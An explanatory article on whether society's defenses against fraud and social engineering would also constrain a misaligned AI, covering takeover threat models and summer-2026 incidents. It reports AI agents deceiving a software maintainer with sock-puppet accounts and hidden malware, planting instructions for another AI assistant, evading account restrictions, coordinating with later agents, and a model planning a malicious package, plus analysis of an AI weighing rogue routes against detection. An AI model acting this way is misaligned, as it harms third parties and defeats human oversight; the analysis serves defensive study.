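# Hardening society against manipulation as a defense against misaligned AI

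## What hardening against manipulation means, and what it is asked to do

Hardening society against manipulation means changing people's habits, institutions and infrastructure so that attempts to manipulate people fail more often, or do less damage when they succeed. For example, a bank might hold a large transfer to a new payee overnight, and a company might teach its staff to call a supplier to confirm any request to change the supplier's account number. Banks, companies and governments pay for such measures to protect against criminals, including, more recently, those who use artificial intelligence (AI) to write messages and imitate voices.

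Some people who study AI risk worry about another kind of deceiver: an AI system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and needs people to give it access, money or approval. In one passage, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that manipulative content helps criminals extract money and sensitive information, and that it could help an AI system evade oversight if people lost control of the system. The passage deals mainly with human misuse, but adds that much of the evidence is also relevant to the other risks. Whether the defenses also apply to those risks is a harder question.

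### Manipulation and its neighbors

Manipulation influences people by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses. Honest persuasion gives people good reasons and leaves them free to weigh those reasons. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed nearly this definition of manipulation in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) discusses it alongside several rivals. Rudinow then dropped pressure as a separate item, because he argued that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a weakness that will stop the target resisting.

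One influential rival defines manipulation as hidden influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. This works well for forged e-mails but badly for nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the target usually sees what is going on. That is a serious omission for anyone designing defenses, because an employee who gives in to a persistent, unpleasant and undisguised caller has no forgery to detect but still needs protection. The broader definition doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common, but that matters more to philosophers than to people designing defenses.

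A request for payment can illustrate the terms. A supplier who shows an accounts clerk the signed contract and the overdue date, and asks for the money, is persuading honestly. A supplier who sends a forged contract is deceiving the clerk, which means deliberately causing a false belief. A supplier who has no contract but hints that the clerk's boss will hear how obstructive the clerk has been is manipulating the clerk, possibly without saying anything false. A stranger who poses as the supplier to divert the money into another account is using social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access, money, information or approval that they should withhold.

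Deception is one of several ways to manipulate someone. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also treat it this way in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, and they separate coercion from manipulation because coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of someone prompting a chatbot to guilt-trip a target into donating to charity. This is manipulation even if the charity is real and every fact in the message is true.

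Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also separate two harms. Manipulation always does harm as a process, because it works against the person's ability to deliberate. It does harm in its outcome only if it succeeds and the change runs against the person's interests. Hardening mostly addresses harmful outcomes, because it tries to make attempts fail, not to prevent them. Their experiments, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, give some reason to keep the two harms separate. How often the tested model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behavior, and the results differed between countries and between subjects such as finance and health. So it seems that whether manipulation works depends on the setting as well as the model's conduct, as hardening assumes.

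Definitions of social engineering vary in scope. The narrowest wording in the *social engineering* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. The *social engineering* entry in the dictionary of SNIA, a data-storage trade association, quotes an international standard that also covers getting people to perform actions. The broader definition is more useful here because a signature or a click on "approve" might help an AI system far more than a password would. Phishing is the common digital form, which NIST describes in terms of authentic-looking but bogus e-mails and fake websites. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person.

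### Misuse, misalignment and a case in between

The same fraudulent e-mail could come from a criminal using a chatbot or from an AI system that nobody told to send it. People who work on AI safety call the first case misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. The second is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend.

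Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for AI that matches or exceeds highly skilled adults, separates misuse, misalignment and mistakes by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, it is the user. In misalignment, the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers". DeepMind uses "knowingly" to mean that the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it, and not as a claim about the machine's inner life. If a system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told the system about the funeral, DeepMind counts that as a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

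In one of DeepMind's examples of misalignment, an AI system manipulates the planners it is helping to design a new city. It settles on one layout for every neighborhood, persuades the planners to adopt it, fabricates polls that show popular support, and hides the negative feedback. No user asked for any of this. To the planners, though, the system would look much like a dishonest consultant, and a planner who commissioned an independent poll might catch either of them.

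A model that deceives a third person to finish an ordinary task is a borderline case between misuse and misalignment. It is hard to call this misuse, because the user meant no harm. But the model is pursuing the user's goal by means the user didn't intend, which doesn't fit the usual picture of misalignment, where a system has acquired a goal of its own. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes an example from July 2026. An agent under test invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, all to complete its assigned exercise and without any instruction to deceive. AISI is unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, which makes "knowingly" harder to apply.

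Such a case counts as misalignment if the definition includes the use of unintended means, but it is weaker evidence about a system with a long-range goal. DeepMind remarks that misalignment is easier to identify and address when the system's goal is short-term. An agent that lies to finish an exercise has little reason to behave well for months while it waits for an opportunity, so it is an easier test of a defense.

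The categories can also mix. DeepMind imagines a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For such cases, DeepMind advises combining the defenses from both categories.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Most proposals for managing AI risk focus on the AI system, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who may use it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call these capability-modifying interventions and argue that society also needs adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which AI capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation therefore excludes building a safer model and covers what a bank or a voter can do when a less safe one is already available.

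Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation partly because AI capabilities become cheaper to build over time. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more groups become able to build a given capability, controlling all of them becomes impractical and, in the researchers' view, undesirable. Safeguards on models also fail, and people with access to the weights can remove them cheaply.

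Bernardi's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites car safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts and crumple zones but also to speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. Climate policy is another precedent, since it also combines prevention, such as emission cuts, with protection, such as flood defenses.

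The framework is a chain of five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Adaptation is possible before each of the last three steps. Avoidance makes the potentially harmful use less likely, defense makes that use less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy reduces the wider impact once the initial harm has occurred.

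Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with spear phishing. A cybercriminal uses a general-purpose model to automate tailored messages to a company's staff, hoping to reach sensitive information on its systems. Sending the messages is the use, and the initial harm occurs if the criminal gets in. In their example, the company makes arms, and the impact is that the criminal sells its secrets to a foreign state, the state copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die.

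To avoid the use, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, so that the criminal has less information for tailoring a message. Governments can make the threat of punishment credible. To defend against the initial harm, the company can train staff to recognize phishing and install tools that warn them of suspect messages. It can also restrict the most sensitive files to very few people, and require even those people to get other employees' approval before opening them. Remedies are for when these measures have failed and the criminal has got in. The company might already have planted false and misleading documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what was stolen. The government might reduce the incentive for staff with the relevant know-how to work for the foreign state, since documents are often of limited use without people who understand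 them.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives a more everyday example, in which scammers e-mail the public to defraud them. In this case, avoidance means passing and visibly enforcing laws, defense means better spam filters and wider public awareness, and remedy means insurance or compensation for victims.

The boundaries are partly a matter of choice. Real events have many causal steps, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that one could map the same case onto the framework in several equally valid ways. They are firm that adaptation supplements limits on AI capabilities and does not excuse risky releases by developers. They use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep adapting. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which aims to measure that capacity, starts from a broader definition of resilience as the ability of communities to cope with outside stresses.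 Hardening is narrower than either sense of resilience, covering only the changes that make manipulation fail more often or do less harm.

### When there is no criminal behind the message

Both versions of the phishing story involve a criminal. The framework mostly assumes one, or at least some human user, as the word "use" in the middle of the chain shows. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "operation" would be the more general term, because in some cases of loss of control there need not be a user.

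Their own example of loss of control adds little to this idea. In it, companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem efficient, until nobody can effectively oversee the result. They propose human sign-off, audits and whistleblower protection as defenses. In this example, institutions give control away without any AI system having to trick anybody. So their examples include people who manipulate with AI and AI systems that gain control without manipulating, but not an AI system that itself manipulates people.

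DeepMind's plan has a similar gap. It lists anti-scam tools under "societal readiness", part of its chapter on misuse, while its approach to misalignment relies on oversight, training, monitoring and computer security. DeepMind says it separates the two risks because defenses against bad human actors differ significantly from defenses against bad AI actors. Yet its plan for containing a misaligned model borrows from computer security and treats the model much like an untrusted employee, with restricted access and logged actions. DeepMind therefore expects some defenses designed for people to work on AI, at least inside the laboratory.

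Work on loss of control has also begun to consider defenses outside the laboratory. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that research has concentrated almost exclusively on alignment and prevention, and considers what society could do once an AI system is operating outside anyone's control. Most of the proposed protections are physical or cryptographic, such as shutdown switches for energy infrastructure that only humans can operate. But Gruetzemacher also builds on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, who want to close off an AI system's reliable options until it has to depend on ones with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. Forcing an AI system to depend on persuasion is reassuring only if persuasion is unreliable, which depends in part on how well people and institutions have prepared.

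Whether a defense against human deceivers also lowers a misaligned AI's chance of success, and by how much, may vary by measure. If an AI system replaced the criminal in the phishing example, the threat of prison would no longer be a deterrent unless a person was helping the system. The effectiveness of requiring a second employee to approve access to the weapon files does not obviously depend on whether a human or an AI makes the request. Insurance would pay the victim in either case, but it would not revoke access that an AI system had already gained. The effect of staff training is harder to predict because it teaches people to recognize the habits of human fraudsters, and an AI system may have different ones.

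The measures fall into three families, which only roughly match the technical, procedural and training-based levels of defense in IEEE's overview *Social Engineering (security)*. Identity verification checks that a party is human, is a particular person, or has the authority it claims. Institutional friction adds delays, limits and extra approvals to actions that are hard to undo. It includes confirmation through another channel, such as calling back on a known number, and it can reduce the damage even after someone has fooled one employee. Media literacy, along with training and warnings, is meant to make people themselves harder to manipulate.

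## The argument that defenses against fraud also constrain a misaligned AI

When an accounts clerk calls a supplier's known number before paying into a new account, the call protects the company from thieves. It might also protect the company from an AI system that diverts money toward a goal nobody gave it. That second benefit is an example of transfer, the effect by which a defense built against human deceivers also lowers a misaligned AI's chance of success. The argument for expecting transfer has four premises:

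1. A misaligned AI would need something from people: permission, physical work, money, accounts, silence or political support.
2. It would seek these things through the channels that fraudsters use.
3. Defenses act on the channel, whoever operates it.
4. No equally good route stays open once people have defended that channel.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, lists resistance to AI-powered persuasion and manipulation among the ways to harden the broader world against rogue AI, alongside better cybersecurity and biosecurity, but he gives it only a phrase. Whether money spent on fighting fraud would build that resistance depends on the four premises, each of which is true only in some circumstances.

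### What an AI system would need from people

An AI system runs on computers that people own, supply with electricity and can switch off. If it pursued a goal against its developers' wishes, it would for now need some people to help it and others not to interfere. Fraudsters need much the same from their victims and helpers. But an AI system might eventually be able to operate without people in ways that a fraudster can't.

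| What the AI system might need | How fraudsters get the same thing | How the need could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | They pose as a manager or a colleague | The system already has the authority |
| Physical work | They recruit couriers with bogus job offers | Robots do the work |
| Money | They divert payments | The system earns or manages money openly |
| Accounts | They talk people out of passwords | The system breaks in by technical means |
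| Silence | They persuade victims to tell nobody | Nobody is watching |
| Political support | They simulate crowds of supporters | Real supporters have their own reasons |

Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and previously led alignment research at OpenAI, discussed the last two needs at the second of the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which was about staying in control of AI that improves itself (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his saying that an AI system working against a company or a government could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other. It could also create confusion, so that if a government took drastic steps to shut AI down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from an AI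 system, a government abusing AI or technology companies abusing it.

An AI system needs less from people it confuses than from people it recruits. A recruit has to do something and might have second thoughts or tell somebody, whereas a confused public only has to hesitate for as long as the system needs.

Ordinary fraud defenses would protect against some of the manipulation a misaligned AI might attempt. Fraudsters already pose as police officers and tax inspectors, and a reliable way to verify official orders would also help data center staff check an order to cut the power or detect a forged order to keep it on. But authentication can't settle who is to blame for a crisis. Governments and companies can abuse AI, so a citizen who suspects them may be right. An AI system may also be able to play two parties off against each other without lying, by giving each one true information that the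 other wants kept secret.

Christiano's definition of an AI takeover describes a situation in which AI systems no longer need people. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes it from the first lecture. AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and even the president of the United States could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview a few days later, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. These estimates cover the whole risk. Christiano did not say how much of it would depend on manipulating people, which is the only part that hardening can affect.

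A better reason to think that people matter in the meantime is that every state has so far depended on human officials, soldiers and police who can question or refuse orders (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*). Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services. So anyone who wanted to control a country, human or machine, has needed many people to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues raise this because they expect it to change as governments automate policing, administration and the military, removing the people who might have refused.

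Earlier takeover scenarios mixed routes that need people with routes that don't. The description of *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), a podcast episode with the researcher Carl Shulman, lists cyberattacks that seize physical infrastructure, mechanical armies, and offers of technology to countries that collaborate. The offers need human partners, but those partners might know exactly whom they are dealing with and what they are getting. The first premise therefore covers more than deception, since an AI system can bribe or bargain for some of what it needs. The premise is true of most large undertakings today, but it becomes less true as people hand more jobs to machines.

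### The fraudster's channels

A channel is whatever connects a deceiver to the person who has to act, such as an e-mail, a phone call, a video meeting, a social media account or an approval form. An AI system can't meet people in person, so it would reach strangers by text, voice and image, much as an overseas fraudster does. This is a reason to expect overlap between the channels each would use, and it doesn't depend on any theory about AI systems' goals.

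Christiano's example in the lectures was the agent that pressured a software maintainer in AISI's July test. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano said that the agent "ran into humans as an obstacle" and then turned to lies and sock puppets, which are fake identities that one party presents as independent people. Fraudsters use this method every day, as when sellers write their own customer reviews, so the maintainer needed the same protection as a target of fraud, a way to tell whether several enthusiastic strangers are really several people. One test of one agent shows that an AI can use fraudsters' methods, but it is little evidence of how often one would.

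A more capable system may have less use for such tricks, because it may already have legitimate access and trust. An assistant that reads a company's mail, drafts its contracts and pays its invoices doesn't need to impersonate anybody. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. They also note that a growing number of people describe AI models as close friends. Identity verification doesn't help against such a system, because it isn't pretending to be anyone else, and a warning about strangers doesn't apply to an adviser someone has consulted every day for a year.

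In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Christiano made a more drastic version of this point. He imagined people delegating the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no alternative to the system they had created, and it could stop them if they tried to withdraw its powers. They would have granted those powers for good reasons, one task at a time, and not because of any single act of fraud.

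The best reply is that employees commit fraud too, so companies have had to protect themselves against people they know and trust. They have one person order goods and another pay for them, cap what one employee can spend, and have auditors check the books. None of these controls depends on whether the employee seems honest. DeepMind's plan to treat a misaligned model much like an untrusted employee applies the same reasoning inside the laboratory, and a bank or a ministry could apply it to an AI system it has bought.

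The reply is good where an institution keeps those controls and people use them. It is weaker where the second approver relies on a summary from the same AI system, because the system then has only one judgment to influence. Occasional checks can also miss a harmful plan. If auditors examine a random tenth of all payments, and the plan takes three payments, the chance that they examine none of the three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Such checks are better at catching habitual thieves, because each new theft gives auditors another chance to find one.

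So the second premise holds best for an AI system trying to get into an institution from outside. For a system that is already inside, the useful fraud defenses are those that deal with dishonest insiders, and public campaigns against scams contribute little.

### Defenses that work whoever is asking

The third premise is true of defenses that act on the transaction, such as an overnight hold on a large transfer. It is less true of spam filters and staff training, which depend on an AI system's messages resembling those of human fraudsters, and least true of the threat of punishment.

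Learned resistance also develops slowly. Kulveit and colleagues describe how societies develop cultural "antibodies" to new technologies, a process that was slow and painful for mass spam, online radicalization and crude propaganda bots. They expect AI to produce subtler variants of all of these faster than people can learn to recognize them. This would weaken the public's resistance to both criminals and misaligned AI.

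On the other hand, criminals now use AI as well. A bank clerk who deals with AI-written messages and imitated voices is practicing against systems similar to those that might one day act without a criminal directing them. That experience is more likely to help against a misaligned AI than experience with letters fraudsters wrote themselves. The advantage shrinks if the misaligned AI is far more capable than the models criminals can get, and whether it would be is part of the larger dispute over superintelligence.

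The economics of fraud provide a more serious objection. Much online fraud relies on volume to make a profit, so a defense can end it without stopping every attempt. Suppose a scam costs $1 per attempt and brings in $2,000 when it succeeds, which happens once in 1,000 attempts. The scammer takes in an average of $2 for every dollar spent. If better warnings reduce the success rate to one in 4,000, each attempt brings in an average of only 50 cents, and a scammer seeking profit will stop. Losses from this scam then fall to zero, even though the warnings reduced the success rate by only three-quarters.

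An AI system that needs only one success wouldn't stop because its attempts had become unprofitable. If defenses cut the success rate from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 4,000, a system that could make 4,000 independent attempts would see its chance of succeeding at least once fall from about 98% to about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why falling fraud losses can exaggerate how well a country is protected against misaligned AI. Losses may fall partly because some scammers quit when fraud stops being profitable and others move on to easier victims. A bank can protect itself from many criminals by being harder to rob than the bank next door, but this doesn't help if an AI system needs something that only that bank has.

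But those 4,000 attempts would be conspicuous. A fraudster whose call fails can dial the next number, whereas a misaligned AI system's failed attempt may show its developers that something is wrong with it, and they can shut it down, retrain it or warn others. Suppose each failed attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading investigators back to the system. After 4,000 failures, the chance that nobody has traced it is about 2%. An AI system that has to stay hidden therefore can't count on being able to fail repeatedly, which is the fraudster's main advantage.

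This is a strong reply if targets report failed attempts and somebody connects the reports. Most people who recognize a scam message probably just delete it. For fraud prevention, that is almost as good as reporting it, since the money is safe either way. Against an AI system making many attempts, a report is worth much more. The reply also assumes that the system has something to lose. If developers already know that a copy is running on computers they don't control, that copy would have less reason to be careful.

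### Routes that need no deception

Even if a misaligned AI needs people, uses the fraudster's channels, and meets defenses that work on it, it might still do something else. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If that is right, closing one path achieves almost nothing. Otherwise, an AI system faces real trade-offs before it attempts anything, and making any path harder changes those trade-offs. Much of the disagreement about hardening is about how many good paths the AI would have left.

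Technical intrusion is the most obvious route. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) contrasts the agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 with the agent that turned to social engineering in AISI's test. Better staff training alone would not fix a flaw in a server. Two other routes require neither hacking nor deception.

#### People may hand over power willingly

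Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and governments even if no AI system schemes to take it. They think these institutions serve people partly because of explicit mechanisms such as voting, strikes and consumer choice, but more importantly because they have always needed human participation. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output, and wages have taken a stable share of around 60% for over a century. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

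If AI systems do the work more cheaply, that dependence fades. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't, and governments that rely on human officials and soldiers fear falling behind other governments. The same pressures affect the economy, culture and the state, so none of them can be relied on to correct the others. A company that grows rich from automation can also spend some of the money on changing the law in its favor. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked, and people might still end up with little influence over what happens, even if they vote and are fairly prosperous. In the worst case, they might be unable to obtain basic necessities.

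Gradual loss of control involves no deceiver for a warning or an identity check to catch. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional, with no single agent and no single defining event. The paper concludes that much of the work of managing the risk would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's economic needs.

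The handover also threatens the defenses. Second approvals and waiting periods slow a company down, so it may remove them to keep up with its rivals. Doing so would make it easier to defraud and easier for a misaligned AI to exploit.

But willing handover and manipulation can occur together. Boards, ministers and voters have to decide what to delegate, and a misaligned adviser could tilt those decisions with invented evidence, as in DeepMind's example of the city planners and the fabricated polls. Checks on the adviser's evidence would help there. Rules requiring human approval also keep people necessary, so a bank that keeps human approval as a protection against fraud preserves a little of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues want to protect. They themselves recommend strengthening human control over key institutions.

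Neither reply addresses the central case, in which people understand the bargain and accept it because it is cheaper. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the scenario on other grounds. It examines two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that all such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. If progress stalled, institutions would have more time to notice and adjust, but it has not stalled through 2026. Gradual disempowerment is best treated as a problem that hardening was not designed to solve, rather than as proof that hardening fails to protect against manipulation.

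#### AI systems may exploit loopholes

In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) describes how rules themselves can be exploited. He defines a hack as something that a system permits but that its designers neither anticipated nor wanted. By this definition, the tax code can be hacked just as software can. It has inputs, outputs and vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities are called loopholes, and accountants and lawyers exploit them. Financial regulations, customer reward programs and elections have loopholes too.

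Someone might tell an AI system to look for profitable loopholes, or the system might find and use one while doing an ordinary task. Schneier considers the unprompted case worse, because people might never learn about it. It happens because people never specify a goal completely. A person sent out for coffee knows without being told not to buy a coffee plantation or grab a stranger's cup. In one experiment, a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to avoid bumping into things learned to drive backward, because it had no sensors at the back. Such behavior counts as misalignment even without a hostile plan.

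In *Prepare for AI Hackers* (Harvard Magazine, 2023), Schneier was certain that human institutions weren't equipped for a flood of attacks devised by AI. Fraud prevention does little to equip them. For example, a shop's rules might let a customer buy something with a discount voucher and return it for the full price. A careful clerk may catch a customer who commits fraud by returning a fake product, but an AI shopping agent that uses the voucher rule returns a real product with a real receipt. The clerk could check the customer's identity, call back on a known number and ask a colleague for a second opinion, and the return would pass every check.

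Some defenses against fraud still limit the damage. A monthly cap on refunds per customer restricts the fraudster and the AI agent equally, even if nobody at the shop has understood the loophole. A waiting period gives the staff a chance to notice an odd pattern and rewrite the rule. This is the best reply to Schneier's point as an objection to hardening, but it covers only the defenses that restrict what can happen. Most fraud prevention consists of telling true claims from false ones, and an AI system that uses a loophole may not make any false claims.

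Delays do not expose deception unless someone runs the right check. Schneier notes that Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them, and that the cheating went unnoticed for years because it is hard to tell what software is doing. A longer wait would not have exposed it unless someone had measured emissions on the road. Schneier adds that an AI system asked to design engine software might find the same cheat on its own if nobody had ruled it out, and that its programmers would be satisfied with the result.

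### What it is worth to close one route

How much hardening achieves depends on what other routes remain open. Suppose an AI system needs a bank to release money and has three options. Deceiving a bank officer would work 30% of the time, breaking into the bank's computers 20%, and exploiting a loophole in its rules 10%. The bank then trains its officers so well that deception works only 5% of the time.

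A system that can choose its route will now use the break-in, so its best chance of success falls from 30% to 20%. The bank has cut the chance of success through deception by 25 percentage points, but the system's best chance has fallen by only 10. Spending more on training to reduce deception from 5% to zero would not lower that best chance any further. To get it below 20%, the bank also has to improve its computer security, and even then the loophole would leave the system a 10% chance.

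This shows that the fourth premise, as stated, is stronger than the argument needs. Hardening has some value as long as the system's next-best route is less likely to succeed than the one people have closed, and it can lower the system's best chance of success by at most the difference between the two. If the break-in had also worked 30% of the time, the training would not have changed that chance.

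The result also depends on whether the system has to choose one route. If it could try all three in turn, with independent chances and no consequences for failing, its probability of succeeding at least once would be about 50% before the training and about 32% afterward, so hardening one route would lower that probability by about 18 percentage points. However, a system that can fail twice without anyone responding is already in a strong position.

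A drop in the chance of success from 30% to 20% may also matter more than it seems. Carlsmith treats the decision to go rogue as a comparison between the AI system's best rogue option and its best alternative, and argues that even partial restrictions on the rogue options can affect that comparison. As an illustration, suppose a system values a successful attempt at 100, a failed one at zero, and continued cooperation at 25. At a 30% chance of success, the attempt is worth 30, so the system prefers it to cooperation. At 20%, the attempt is worth only 20, so the system prefers to cooperate. Nobody knows the real values, and if a system's goals give it almost no reason to cooperate, the chance of success might have to fall far lower than staff training could bring it. Carlsmith also doubts that people could robustly block a superintelligent system's options without trustworthy help from better-than-human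 AI.

Hardening people against deception reduces a plan's chance of success much more when the plan requires deceiving several of them. Suppose an AI system must deceive an engineer who grants access, a finance officer who releases money and a technician who installs equipment. If it has a 50% chance with each, and the three are independent, it has a 12.5% chance of deceiving them all (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If training and better procedures halve its chance with each person to 25%, its chance of deceiving all three falls to about 1.6% (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). The plan becomes eight times less likely to work, even though each person is still fooled a quarter of the time.

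That result assumes that the three people's decisions are independent and that the system gets only one try with each person. If a single forged message convinced either all three people or none of them, the hardening would reduce the system's chance of success only from 50% to 25%. If the system could approach four different engineers, four finance officers and four technicians, and needed only one of each, its chance would be about 82% before the hardening and 32% after. Institutions can limit the number of tries, however. If a finance officer refuses a strange request and tells the others about it, the system loses most of its remaining tries.

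Defenses against fraud should also constrain a misaligned AI when its plan can't succeed without manipulating people. In the plan with three people, every human step is required, so making any one of them less likely to succeed reduces the whole plan's chance of success in proportion. In the bank example, the human step is optional. If the system that needs three people could also get what it wanted through a break-in that works 20% of the time, it would have preferred the break-in from the start, and the drop from 12.5% to 1.6% would not have changed its best chance of success.

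An institution can sometimes turn an optional step into a required one. Suppose the bank's three routes all ended with the same officer, who had to approve the payment in person, and the original figures of 30%, 20% and 10% already included a 50% chance of fooling that officer into approving it. Reducing that chance to 25% would halve all three figures, so the AI system's best chance would fall to 15%. The bank would benefit without knowing which route the system was going to take.

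A company can also lose the benefit of these defenses without meaning to. It might train its clerks to confirm changes to account numbers by phone, then let an AI agent approve routine invoices because the clerks are slow. The clerks would still be hard to fool, but an attacker could get those invoices approved without dealing with them.

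## The incidents disclosed in summer 2026: which ordinary defenses stopped AI agents

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked outsiders. The outsiders had no warning that an AI system might attack them without a human directing it. They had only their existing defenses against intruders and fraudsters, so the incidents are an unplanned test of whether those defenses also work against AI agents acting on their own.

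The agents were working on capture-the-flag challenges or similar tasks. In such a challenge, an agent has to break into computers on a practice network and find a hidden piece of data, the "flag".

### Fake reviewers in an open-source project

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate attacks.

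That agent, which ran on Mythos 5, apparently mistook a stranger's open-source project for part of the exercise. As SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains, the developer's e-mail address used a domain name that the agent had seen in the practice network. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent proposed a change containing hidden malicious code.

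The maintainer refused the change, but Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, saw the danger first and warned in the project's public discussion that the change contained malware. The agent altered the code, said the malicious part had been left in by accident after private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept. The agent then used a second account to say that it had reviewed the change and thought it would be useful. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), the agent planned to post this endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would look independent.

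The trick partly worked. Demir, who didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent, told Reuters that the two accounts made him begin to doubt his own conclusion. To settle the matter, he ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do little damage, and used Claude to help evaluate it. The code was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request. According to the diagram Willison describes, the agent briefly had access to the sandbox during Demir's test. If Demir had run the code on an ordinary computer, the agent would probably have gained access to that instead.

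So Demir was not immune to manipulation, but the project was protected because Demir could check the claim without relying on anyone in the conversation. More endorsements would have put more pressure on Demir, but they would not have changed what the code did when it ran. The check was similar to an accounts clerk calling a supplier's known number, and it worked for the same reason, even though the other party was not human.

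The agent tried other ways to get the same approval. It e-mailed two developers under invented names, sometimes with malicious downloads, and planted instructions meant for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. AISI reports that the most serious attempts all failed and that it has found no resulting real-world harm.

GitHub, the website that hosts the project, suspended one account, and an agent appealed the suspension. GitHub's restrictions on new users did not stop the agent from creating accounts, but they led it to route traffic through an anonymity network. That traffic set off an alarm at AISI on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour. A defense can therefore help even when an attacker gets past it, if doing so leaves traces and somebody is watching for them.

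However, suspending an account or ending a run sets agents back less when later agents can pick up where earlier ones stopped. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

AISI credits human judgment, standard good practice and caution about AI-generated code with preventing the worst outcomes. But it says that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The project, for example, was lucky to have a reader who was suspicious, had time to argue, and knew how to test the code safely. A maintainer working alone might have had only the two friendly accounts to rely on.

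### A phone number that delayed a model without stopping it

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 runs had found three incidents in which a model broke into real organizations' systems. The company later found a fourth, from January 2026, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

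One of the original three incidents provides the best evidence on identity checks. Mythos 5 had found a document in which the exercise's fictional company told its developers to install a certain software package. No such package existed, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Publishing there required an account, which required an e-mail address, which in turn required a phone number.

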